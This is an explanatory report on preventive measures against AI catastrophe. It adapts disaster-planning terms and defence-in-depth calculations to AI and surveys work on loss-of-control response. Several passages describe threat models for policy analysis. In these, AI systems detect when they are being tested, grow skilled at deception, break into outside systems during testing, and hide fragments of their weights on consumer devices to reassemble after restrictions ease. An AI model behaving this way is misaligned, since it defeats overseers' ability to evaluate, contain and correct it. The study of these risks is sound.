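# Preventive measures against catastrophe from advanced AI

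## The terms of disaster planning and how they apply to AI

Preventive measures against catastrophe from advanced AI are limits, safeguards and restrictions put in place before any catastrophic incident to make one less likely or less harmful. A developer may leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, put barriers around the finished model, or restrict who may use it and for what. The model is usually a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Response measures, such as cutting the power to a system that is already attacking other computers, are used to contain or end an incident after it has begun.

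Governments make much the same distinction when they plan for floods and earthquakes, and people who write about AI risk borrow many of their terms from that work. Some of those terms have changed meaning, so a reader who moves between the two fields can easily misjudge what a measure is supposed to do.

### The phases of emergency management

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) generally divides emergency management into four phases, described in its *Mitigation and the Emergency Management Cycle*. In the preparedness phase, officials write plans and test them in exercises before a disaster. Response deals with the immediate effects of a disaster, above all with saving lives. Recovery is the long return to normal, or to something sturdier than before. Mitigation means building or rebuilding so as to "reduce the risk more permanently". FEMA draws the other phases as a circle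 with mitigation in the middle, because a town can mitigate risk before a flood or while it repairs the damage from the last one.

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2009) defines hazard mitigation more narrowly, as "sustained action taken to reduce or eliminate the long-term risk" that hazards pose to life and property. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes the regulations, showed the same wording in February 2026. Because the action must be sustained and address long-term risk, raising a house on stilts counts as mitigation, but stacking sandbags at its door on the night of a flood does not.

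The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) distinguishes prevention from mitigation. UNDRR's *Prevention* defines the first as "activities and measures to avoid existing and new disaster risks", with the intention of avoiding harm completely. Examples are an embankment that eliminates flood risk, a ban on settlement in a high-risk zone, and a vaccine. Mitigation applies to harm that can't be fully prevented. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017) defines it as "the lessening or minimizing of the adverse impacts of a hazardous event" and includes hazard-resistant construction as an example. The same measure can fall under either term depending on the severity of the event, since an embankment that keeps out an ordinary flood may only reduce the flooding in a severe one. Almost no measure against AI catastrophe could eliminate a risk altogether, so this report uses "preventive measure"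 to cover both prevention and mitigation.

"Prevention" also means different things to different agencies. FEMA's *National Preparedness Goal* lists five mission areas instead of four phases, and it defines prevention as stopping a threatened or actual act of terrorism. An American official can therefore correctly call a levee mitigation while a UN official, using the UN's definitions, correctly calls it prevention.

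In the terminology that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in February 2017, preparedness is the knowledge and capacities that let people anticipate, respond to and recover from a disaster. It includes contingency plans, stockpiles, training and field exercises, which help the response succeed but do not prevent the disaster. FEMA's *Preparedness* is broader and covers the planning and training behind all five mission areas. Writers on AI also use the word broadly. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) applies it to efforts to predict, detect or prevent AI emergencies, and its advice to the US government includes emergency drills, staffed hotlines and the protection of model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it. Here, preparedness has the narrower sense of work done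 beforehand so that a response will succeed, so emergency drills count as preparedness and protecting model weights counts as a preventive measure.

Planners need both because of residual risk, the risk that remains once the measures are in place. The United Nations definition includes the duty to maintain emergency services for this risk, so somebody has to be ready to deal with whatever the embankment does not stop.

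### Two meanings of "mitigation"

In AI safety, a mitigation is almost any control on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "risk mitigation" for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. This definition isn't limited to long-term measures or to those taken before an incident, so it includes a filter that blocks a single dangerous answer, a monitor that halts an AI agent halfway through a task, and an emergency shutdown.

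In both disaster planning and AI, mitigation can include making harm less likely. FEMA's older guidance, as quoted in the IAEM course unit on mitigation, refers to lasting reduction in the probability of hazard events as well as in exposure and potential loss. The fields differ over whether the reduction must be lasting. They also disagree, to a lesser extent, about insurance. FEMA's *National Mitigation Framework* (2016) counts action to "avoid, reduce, or transfer" risk, and insurance transfers the cost of a flood without preventing the damage. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately leave out transfer and acceptance because neither reduces harm, and they align their term with "risk reduction" in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards. UNDRR warns that climate policy uses the word differently, to mean cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

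A regulator who reads that a developer has "mitigations" for some danger cannot tell from the word whether they are already in force or would start only after something has gone wrong. The term "preventive measure" removes this ambiguity because it covers only what is in force before any triggering incident.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

What can a preventive measure change? The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in a glossary entry that Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Hazard Impact) Mitigation* reproduces, names three targets: hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a page on UNDRR's information site, turns them into a formula:

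Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of potential harm, intended or not. Exposure is the people, systems and assets that the hazard can reach, and vulnerability is how easily they are damaged. When risk is calculated by multiplying the three, the main lesson is that bringing any one of them close to zero brings the risk down too. The formula should not be taken too literally, since the United Nations definition says only that disaster risk is a function of these three factors and a fourth, capacity, meaning the resources a community has for managing the danger.

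According to PreventionWeb, some of the new housing built in the Indonesian province of Aceh after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was on flood-prone land. The floodwater is the hazard. The families in the new houses are the exposure, which the rebuilding created. Their vulnerability depends on details such as whether the floors stand above the waterline and whether a road leads out. Planners can reduce the hazard by holding the water back, the exposure by building elsewhere, and the vulnerability by building better houses.

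The same terms apply to an AI model that can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. This ability is real. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Here the model is the hazard, and the exposure is every hospital, bank or waterworks whose machines an attacker can reach over a network. A hospital that runs outdated software and keeps no separate copy of its records is highly vulnerable, while one that can restore everything overnight is much less so. (Security engineers use "vulnerability" for a single flaw in a program, as in the 77% figure, while disaster planners use it for the condition of the whole hospital.) The remedies correspond to those in Aceh: limiting what the model can do, taking the waterworks' pump controls off the internet,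 and repairing the software.

The official definition of a hazard can include advanced AI because it covers human activity, and PreventionWeb lists "cyberhazards" among technological hazards, along with dam failures and chemical spills. But UNDRR's *Hazard* excludes armed conflict, and a hazard that comes from an agent with aims, who can choose when, where and how to act, is instead called a threat.

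Nobody can stop the rain that causes floods, so the United Nations notes on prevention focus on exposure and vulnerability where a risk cannot be eliminated. AI developers, by contrast, create the hazard themselves, so they can reduce it at the source or, in principle, decline to build it.

### Three families of measures

Preventive measures for AI fall into three families, each with a rough counterpart in the way a town protects itself.

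| Family | Meaning | Counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design limit | A limit on what a system is built to know, do or become | Building code | Training data without instructions for making dangerous pathogens |
| Structural safeguard | A standing physical, technical or organisational barrier around a system, or around what it could harm | Levee | A sealed-off computing environment; tight control over who can copy the weights |
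| Deployment restriction | A limit on who may use a model, for what, where and from when, including use inside the developer's company | Zoning | Access for approved security teams only |

Like a building code, which fixes the properties of a house before anyone moves in, a design limit fixes the properties of a model before anyone uses it. Both also depend on inspection; the United Nations notes call systematic enforcement a critical support for any code. But they act on different parts of the formula, because a building code makes the house better able to withstand a hazard, while a design limit makes the model itself less hazardous.

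Levees are a closer match. A barrier around an AI system leaves the system's abilities unchanged, just as a levee leaves the river unchanged, so if either fails, the full force of the hazard comes through. Like a levee, a barrier can be built around the source of the hazard, in this case the AI system, or around something that needs protection, such as a hospital.

Zoning limits building on land that floods, and a deployment restriction similarly keeps a model away from the users or settings where it could do the most damage. Mistakes can be harder to correct with AI, however. A council that has zoned badly can still forbid further building, but a developer that has published a model's weights has far fewer options. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is monitoring.

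The word "structural" has a different meaning in disaster planning than it does for AI. In UNDRR's *Structural and non-structural measures* (2017), it refers to physical construction and engineering, such as dams and levees, while building codes and land-use laws count as non-structural. A structural safeguard for AI can be organisational, such as a rule that two employees must approve any copying of the weights. Ziosi and colleagues sort AI mitigations by the level at which they act, from the data and the model up to the system and the wider ecosystem. Design limits act mostly on the data and the model, and the other families of measures are spread across the other levels.

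### Misuse and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The two main routes to catastrophe are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. Loss of control, which the report classes as a malfunction, is a state in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Systemic risks, such as job losses or a decline in people's capacity to think for themselves, also matter, but they build up through widespread use and have no obvious triggering incident for a preventive measure to precede.

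Less severe misuse is already common. Criminals use AI for scams and blackmail, and state-linked attackers use it in cyber operations. The usual example of catastrophic misuse is biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. They add that it is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back. Wasil and colleagues work through two misuse scenarios, one in which users bypass a public model's safeguards and develop a biological weapon, and one in which a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful system.

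The loss-of-control scenario does not require a malicious person. A developer that fears its competitors uses a new system for AI research, even though tests have shown that the system has dangerous capabilities. The research speeds up, and the system becomes good at hacking and deception. It can also recognise when it is being tested, so the evaluators no longer know how far to trust their results. Because all of this happens inside the company, deployment restrictions have to cover internal use. The scenario also shows why misuse and loss of control call for partly different measures. Checking customers' identities, for example, helps against misuse but does nothing about a system that has no customers yet.

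Wasil and colleagues present this as a plausible scenario, not a forecast. It relies on disputed assumptions, including that progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems do AI research. Bengio and colleagues judged that then-current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but noted that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Their evidence ends before December 2025, so it does not cover the 2026 incidents in which AI agents being tested broke into outside organisations' systems.

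Harms like these have already happened, so "before any incident" means before a catastrophic one. The United Nations terminology separates small-scale disasters, which affect local communities, from large-scale ones, in which a whole society needs national or international help. A catastrophe is among the most severe large-scale disasters or exceeds them. A barrier that a developer adds after a contained break-in is still a preventive measure against a catastrophe, much as raising a house during flood repairs mitigates the next flood.

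## Telling preventive measures from response measures

Sorting measures into preventive and response requires naming the incident first. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly advise people tracing how an AI system could cause harm to start with the particular use, harm or impact of interest and then work out the other steps around it. As before, the incident here is the start of a catastrophe, such as when an AI system begins copying itself onto computers its developer does not control.

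### Three tests

Whether a measure is preventive or a response depends on when it begins to act, not when it is installed. For example, builders put in both the brick wall between two flats and the ceiling sprinklers before any fire. The wall is a preventive measure because it already blocks the path a fire would take, while the sprinklers are a response measure because they do nothing until the room gets hot.

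The trigger test is based on what has to happen before a measure works. A fire-resistant wall needs no trigger, sprinklers need heat, and a fire brigade needs a telephone call. Each trigger adds a way to fail, because a detector can miss the fire and the person who hears the alarm can hesitate. A measure with a trigger is still preventive if the trigger comes before the incident. For example, a filter on a chatbot's answers acts only when a user asks for something forbidden, and if it works, no incident begins.

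The quantity test classifies a measure by whether it changes the chance that an incident starts, the chance that it spreads, or the damage it does. The test identifies a measure's benefit but doesn't determine whether the measure is preventive. For example, a hospital that keeps its patient records on a separate network is no less likely to be attacked, but it will lose less when an attack comes. The separation is still a preventive measure because it is in force the whole time.

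Writing a plan or stocking a warehouse has no effect until a response begins, so it counts as preparedness.

### Hard cases

Suppose a company builds a switch so that somebody can cut the power to a data centre if the AI system inside starts attacking other computers. The company may install the switch years in advance, but the AI system runs exactly as it would without the switch until somebody uses it. The switch is a response measure, and building and testing it is preparedness. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) also classes such "circuit breakers" as response, and compares them with the rules that halt American stock trading during a steep fall and the systems that quickly shut down a nuclear reactor.

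However, some of the circuit breakers Gruetzemacher lists for a single facility are structural safeguards, because they constrain the system during normal operation. These are sandboxing (running the system in a sealed-off environment), limits on how fast a system may make decisions, and checkpoints where a human must approve the next step. A regulator told that a data centre has circuit breakers should find out which ones already restrain the system and which would have to detect trouble first.

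One of Gruetzemacher's proposals has both preventive and response elements. Robots would stop unless they periodically received cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure under human control. The requirement is preventive because it applies from the first day, but withholding authorisation is a response, and somebody has to notice the problem in time to do it.

Gruetzemacher also argues that a credible ability to contain a rogue AI system would deter it from trying to escape. If so, a shutdown mechanism could make an incident less likely even if no one used it. But this only works on a system that weighs its chances of escaping and believes that people would shut it down, and Gruetzemacher gives no evidence that any system reasons this way.

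Continuous monitoring is harder to classify because its role depends on what happens after it detects something. When a monitor detects a request for help with a weapon and the developer's software blocks the answer, the monitor is part of a preventive measure. When it alerts staff that a model is already copying itself across a cloud provider's machines, it is part of a response. The same monitor can serve both purposes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used continuous monitoring to detect and stop scams, influence operations and malware campaigns that relied on its models. The monitoring was a response to those campaigns and may have prevented larger ones.

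Rehearsing an incident plan is preparedness rather than prevention. RAND, an American research organisation, runs "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exercises in which participants act out a meeting of senior US national security officials and recommend how the government should respond to an AI crisis. Such practice may make a real response faster, which lowers the chance that an incident spreads. It helps stop an incident from starting only if participants find a gap, such as an unguarded copy of a model's weights, and somebody then closes it. In that case, the preventive measure is closing the gap rather than the exercise that revealed it.

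Depending on the incident, a pause after a minor incident may be only a response, or it may also be a preventive measure against catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Google, which temporarily stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people in February 2024 after a problem with the results. That pause was only a response, because it addressed a product fault that did not threaten catastrophe. When OpenAI stopped training a powerful model in 2026 because its test agents had broken into another company's systems, the pause was both a response to the break-in and a preventive measure against catastrophe. Such a pause helps prevent catastrophe only while it lasts, unless the developer uses the time to fix something.

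### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts defences into three layers by something close to the quantity test. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens, response lowers the chance that it grows to a global scale, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, either because it kills everyone or because the survivors never recover.

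Prevention in this sense covers less than the term "preventive measure" does. A large asteroid, for example, does global damage at once, which leaves no time to react after it hits. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still put advance work to limit the damage in the response layer, because it affects what happens after the impact. Much of that work would be preventive by the timing test. They acknowledge that the boundaries aren't sharp and that one activity may help at several stages.

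To cause extinction, a risk has to get past all three layers, so its probability is a product:

p = p1 × p2 × p3

Here p1 is the chance that a catastrophe starts, p2 is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and p3 is the chance that it is final if it becomes global. (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write c, g and e.) Suppose, for illustration, that p1 is 2%, p2 is 20% and p3 is 5%. The chance of a final catastrophe is then 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any one of the three reduces that chance to 1 in 10,000.

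This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare layers by how many times one can halve each probability, rather than by how many percentage points one can remove. Reducing p1 by one point, from 2% to 1%, halves the final risk, while reducing p2 by one point, from 20% to 19%, cuts it by only a twentieth.

Most people also care about catastrophes that fall short of the final outcome. Suppose that the start of the event costs 1 unit of harm, its spread adds 100, and the final outcome adds 10,000. The expected harm is then

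p1(1 + p2(100 + p3 × 10,000)) = 0.02 × (1 + 0.20 × 600) = 2.42

and the layers are no longer interchangeable:

| Change | Chance of the final outcome | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 2.42 |
| Halve p1 (start) | 1 in 10,000 | 1.21 |
| Halve p2 (spread) | 1 in 10,000 | 1.22 |
| Halve p3 (final outcome) | 1 in 10,000 | 1.42 |

Of the 2.42 units, 0.02 come from the start, 0.40 from the spread and 2.00 from the final outcome. Halving p1 halves all three, while halving p3 halves only the last. Acting early has a small advantage in this example because the final outcome dominates the total. If the final loss were 1,000 instead of 10,000, the expected harm would be 0.62, and halving p1 would reduce it to 0.31 but halving p3 only to 0.52. If the final loss were a million, halving either would have almost the same effect. The argument about prevention is therefore partly about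 how bad extinction would be. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that on many moral views extinction would be far worse than the deaths involved, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

The formula leaves out cost. Halving a probability that is close to 100% may be much harder than halving a small one, which is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend little on stopping a large asteroid strike from becoming global. Each layer also has a limited number of cheap improvements, so a planner with a large budget should usually spend on all three layers, while a planner with a small budget may do best to spend it all on a single layer.

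A planner also cannot estimate the three numbers separately and then multiply them, because p2 is the chance of spread *given* that prevention has failed, and that chance depends on how it failed. An AI system that escaped by deceiving its overseers may also be able to deceive the people sent to contain it. An estimate of p2 based on past failures of ordinary computers would probably be too low.

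Layers can also fail together without deception. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the airport was too congested to keep taxiing planes off the route used for take-off. They add that layers may interfere with each other. For instance, traffic restrictions during a pandemic could slow the research that would make the disease survivable.

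### Where official schemes and response plans draw the line

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, which are prevention, early warning, rescue and reconstruction. The National Technical Committee 260, which writes the country's cybersecurity standards, used the same phases in its September 2025 guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI. Zhang and colleagues propose AI measures for each phase. The table re-sorts some of these measures by the tests above.

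| Phase in China's scheme | Measure that Zhang and colleagues propose | Class under the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards tied to dangerous capabilities | Preventive measure |
| Prevention and preparedness | Channels for reporting incidents to government | Preparedness |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities | Support for preventive measures |
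| Monitoring and early warning | Watching computing clusters for AI systems that copy themselves | Part of a response |
| Response and rescue | Suspending access to a critically dangerous model | Response measure, or preventive if nothing has happened yet |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Better safeguards after an investigation | Preventive measure against the next incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Regular tabletop exercises | Preparedness |

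A Chinese official's "prevention and preparedness" can thus mean a safeguard already in operation or a telephone line that nobody has used yet. Zhang and colleagues use "emergency preparedness" for measures that make a catastrophe less likely. Using fire safety as an analogy, they say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. Their main proposal is that regulators require frontier safety policies, in which developers commit to stated safeguards at stated levels of capability.

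In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues group their advice under detection, escalation, and "containment and mitigation". They found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. This is a serious gap by the trigger test, since a response measure with no agreed trigger may never start. They also warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain an AI system, and that containment may fail if the system gains control over significant resources before anyone notices.

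Under "containment and mitigation", Somani and colleagues also recommend protecting model weights, improving developers' safety culture, and building safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. None of these measures contains an incident that has already begun, so a government could follow much of the advice under that heading and still be unable to stop a runaway system.

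Gruetzemacher separates the two more sharply, with response measures starting after people have detected and verified that a system is out of control. Containment comes first and cuts off what the system needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or electric power. "Threat neutralization" must then remove the system before anyone turns these back on, or the incident may resume. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that has hidden pieces of its own weights on consumers' devices, along with a program that reads the news and reassembles the system once people relax the restrictions.

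This plan also shows how much harm a response can do. Gruetzemacher sorts containment into classes 0, 1 and 2. Class 0 affects no more than a single data centre. Class 1 might shut down cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as the power supply, and it would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Under the plan, officials should use a class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would do. In the worked example, halving p2 had no downside. A Class 2 response might halve p2 but cause a catastrophe of its own, and after a false alarm it would do that harm with no benefit.

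Gruetzemacher further separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". A response plan is no use in the impossible cases, so for those Gruetzemacher advises building resilience, meaning physical and institutional conditions that keep containment possible. One example is a way to shut down power stations by hand that no cyberattack can bypass. All of this work has to happen beforehand, and some of it, such as controls on equipment that could make dangerous pathogens, is preventive by all the tests, although Gruetzemacher presents resilience as an alternative to the field's usual focus on prevention.

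### What a response to loss of control would need

Plans for loss of control are recent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sets out degrees of loss of control and tools for policymakers, and Gruetzemacher calls it the most specific plan to date. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out whether governments could carry out any of these plans.

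Mengesha and colleagues object to the usual method, in which officials rank risks by likelihood and impact and then prepare for the worst. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000. Mengesha and colleagues would instead collect many different scenarios, without ranking them by probability, and work out what a government must be able to do in each.

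Their pilot covers four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. For each threat they asked three either-or questions, such as whether the harm is intended, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. They describe a government's abilities as pairs of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment". Raters then judge whether each ability applies to a scenario, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. Raters also score how well it would work and how much it would harm others.

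Existing institutions seemed able to handle part of the biological and cyber scenarios, but much less of the scenarios involving loss of control or concentration of power. Handling some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 abilities the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. A government with an independent 90% chance of getting each of the 12 right would get them all right only 28% of the time.

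These results are weak evidence, because the team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on its list, rated each at most twice, and says it is not strongly committed to the findings. If they are roughly right, though, a nearly complete response to loss of control may be little better than no response. This strengthens the case for preventive measures, which can each do some good alone, though Mengesha and colleagues conclude instead that governments should find and fill the gaps.

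### Anticipation against resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that society should generally favor resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear, over anticipation, in which planners try to predict dangers and prevent them. Since planners cannot foresee most dangers, he thought they would spend heavily on the wrong ones and leave society with less to use against the dangers that did arrive. He allowed that anticipation makes sense for dangers that people can predict well.

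The British influenza plan was largely a plan for responding to a pandemic, and it failed because it suited the wrong disease. It looks like an example of what Wildavsky feared because poor predictions can spoil a response as easily as they spoil prevention. His argument supports general capacity, such as spare hospital beds or engineers who can restore any kind of system, over measures built for one scenario, whether they act before or after an incident.

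In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They warn that drastic measures meant to control a superintelligent system would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI from most people, "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Resilience spreads defences across society, so no single failure removes them all.

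Relying on a chokepoint is dangerous when there are no other defences behind it. But a chokepoint is much easier to guard than thousands of hospitals and waterworks, each with its own budget and old software, and a delay at the chokepoint gives all of them more time to improve. The chokepoint's brittleness is therefore a good reason to add other defences while still guarding it.

Bernardi and colleagues take this more moderate position. They divide measures into those that change which AI capabilities exist or who gets them, and those that adapt society to capabilities already available. Adaptation can reduce harmful use, block the first harm that results, or limit the later damage. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to send convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff addresses harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails and let very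 few people open sensitive files (defence), or plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief gains less (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why controls on AI itself won't be enough. First, training a model of a given ability gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. Second, safeguards fail because people can trick models, steal them or remove the protections from published weights. Third, a restriction that keeps knowledge of viruses from a terrorist may also keep it from a medical student.

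The cost argument is strongest for capabilities that have been around for a few years. It applies less to the newest and most dangerous models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. Bernardi and colleagues accept that controls may remain more feasible if they target the leading models rather than every model above a fixed level. They also recommend staged release, in which a developer makes a model available gradually, because it gives society more time to adapt. On this view, restricting deployment and adapting to AI are parts of the same plan.

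*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, draws a comparison with cars. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. But societies learned this over decades, from a very large number of crashes, none of which threatened a whole society.

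The core argument for prevention is that some harms may spread too fast for anyone to react, and some cannot be undone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that a risk which appears and grows very quickly leaves little opportunity to respond. They also consider the speculative case of an AI agent that deliberately tries to leave no survivors, and could anticipate and counter people's plans for survival. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that earlier safety regimes built their ability to coordinate through experience, and that more severe harms and shorter response times make such learning undesirable or infeasible for AI. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI development could outpace society's ability to adapt, which would be a particular problem where the damage is permanent.

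Supporters of resilience have two good replies. First, whether a threat moves too fast for a response depends on how quickly the defence can act, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues themselves note that better technology and institutions allow faster responses. An automatic circuit breaker, for example, can act without waiting for a committee's decision. Second, prevention will sometimes fail. Mengesha doubts that even 99% reliable prevention could guarantee containment in a complex system. If there were 100 independent occasions for failure and the safeguard had a 99% chance of holding each time, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%.

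Mengesha criticises frontier safety policies for concentrating on prevention and neglecting coordination, but says that preventive investment still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk. The criticism is about where additional effort would do the most good. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for given scenarios in advance, so that they don't first learn each other's plans during a crisis.

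The two camps are closer than their vocabulary suggests, because "resilience" has several meanings. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use it for what saves humanity after a global catastrophe, while Bernardi and colleagues use it for society's capacity to adapt. Much of the adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues recommend, such as restricting access to sensitive files, is in force before any incident and so is preventive by the timing test. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to put the standing defences around the AI system or around everything it might harm. Defences around the possible victims are reasonable against email fraud, where each loss is limited and the victims can learn. They are a poor substitute for measures on the system itself when the risk is a loss of control that people might be unable to reverse.

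### What disaster spending can teach

Disaster policy is one of the few areas where the returns to acting early have been measured. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined US data on natural disasters, government spending and election results. They estimate that each $1 spent on what they call preparedness avoided about $15 in future damage. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* studies similarly found that American mitigation projects save more than they cost on average.

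Healy and Malhotra found, however, that voters rewarded the president's party for delivering disaster relief but not for investing in preparedness. This gives politicians who want to win the next election a reason to wait for a disaster and then spend on relief, and Healy and Malhotra conclude that the government underinvests in preparedness as a result.

The 15-to-1 ratio doesn't transfer directly to AI. Floods and storms recur, so economists can compare places and years in which governments spent different amounts. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. The estimate also applies to a particular kind of spending at its level at the time, and further dollars might have returned less. Attackers also look for weaknesses in defenses, which floods and storms don't do. Finally, the ratio covers a broad category of spending, so it can't show whether a preventive measure against AI would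 beat an equally early investment in response.

The finding about voters may carry over better, because it concerns how people vote rather than anything specific to floods. It casts doubt on Gruetzemacher's claim that resilience is politically easy compared with slowing AI down, since hardening the power grid or storing food for a disaster that may never come is the kind of spending voters gave no credit for. Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic about the politics of their own proposal. They say governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because it takes competent everyday policymaking, and that officials find it easier to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large.

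Mengesha argues that developers underinvest in the ability to absorb shocks because they would bear the costs while everyone would share the benefits. Their safety policies concentrate on prevention, whereas Healy and Malhotra found the opposite bias in government. A developer can test and restrict its own model, but it can't order a hospital to keep backups or a cloud company to cut off a customer. A government can require both, but it has to do so before a disaster, when voters are less likely to reward it.

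## Estimating how much harm a preventive measure averts

There is no record of past AI catastrophes, so anyone estimating what a preventive measure is worth has to start by describing how the harm would come about and judging each part of that description.

Risk-management standards divide this work into stages, which Ziosi and colleagues list as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For a single measure, planning means deciding beforehand how much risk is acceptable. The analyst then maps the paths that lead to harm and marks the point on each path where the measure acts. Next comes the expected harm, which is probability times severity, added up over the possible outcomes. The analyst estimates it without the measure and with it:

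Net benefit = expected harm without the measure − expected harm with it − cost of the measure

Last, the analyst compares the residual risk with the limit set in the planning stage. This is separate from asking whether the measure is worth its cost, because a cheap filter that stops one attack in ten may be worth buying and still leave a model far too dangerous to release.

### Mapping the paths to harm

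Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to map how failures cause harm. They list the parts of a machine, the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure, then score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A valve that could stick without anyone noticing until the boiler burst would get a high score, so engineers would address it early.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the idea to AI in a looser form, which the paper says is not a standard FMEA. It gives no scores and no probability of extinction. It breaks a catastrophe into transitions: an AI-related process has serious effects in the world, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. Each transition needs its own evidence. For example, proof that an AI system can do serious damage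 doesn't show that the damage would spread or that nobody could stop it.

Someone choosing a measure needs to know which transition it blocks. Blocking a transition lowers the risk on that path, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that other paths may remain and that several may share a weakness. They also describe a path with no starting incident, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. An analyst who begins every map with a break-in or an escape would miss this path.

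FMEA is also limited because it looks for parts that break. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue that harm inside an AI company can arise from the way people, software and rules interact, even when every component works. They therefore set aside both FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the component failures behind it.

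Their main alternative is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of keeping control. The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them. STPA calls these states hazards, a word that disaster planning uses differently. The analyst then draws a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For every command, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe, for instance because it is missing or late, and then looks for causes.

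Carlucci and colleagues tried this on a generic frontier AI company, constructed from public documents, whose staff use an AI agent to write the company's own code. Their diagram of the company has three controllers: a safety and security team, the software engineers, and the agent itself. One dangerous state is a mismatch between the safeguards and what the current model can do. One unsafe command is a shutdown order given after the agent has already caused harm. This could happen even if the shutdown switch works, for example because the safety team saw the problem but had to wait for approval, or because the warning sat in a queue.

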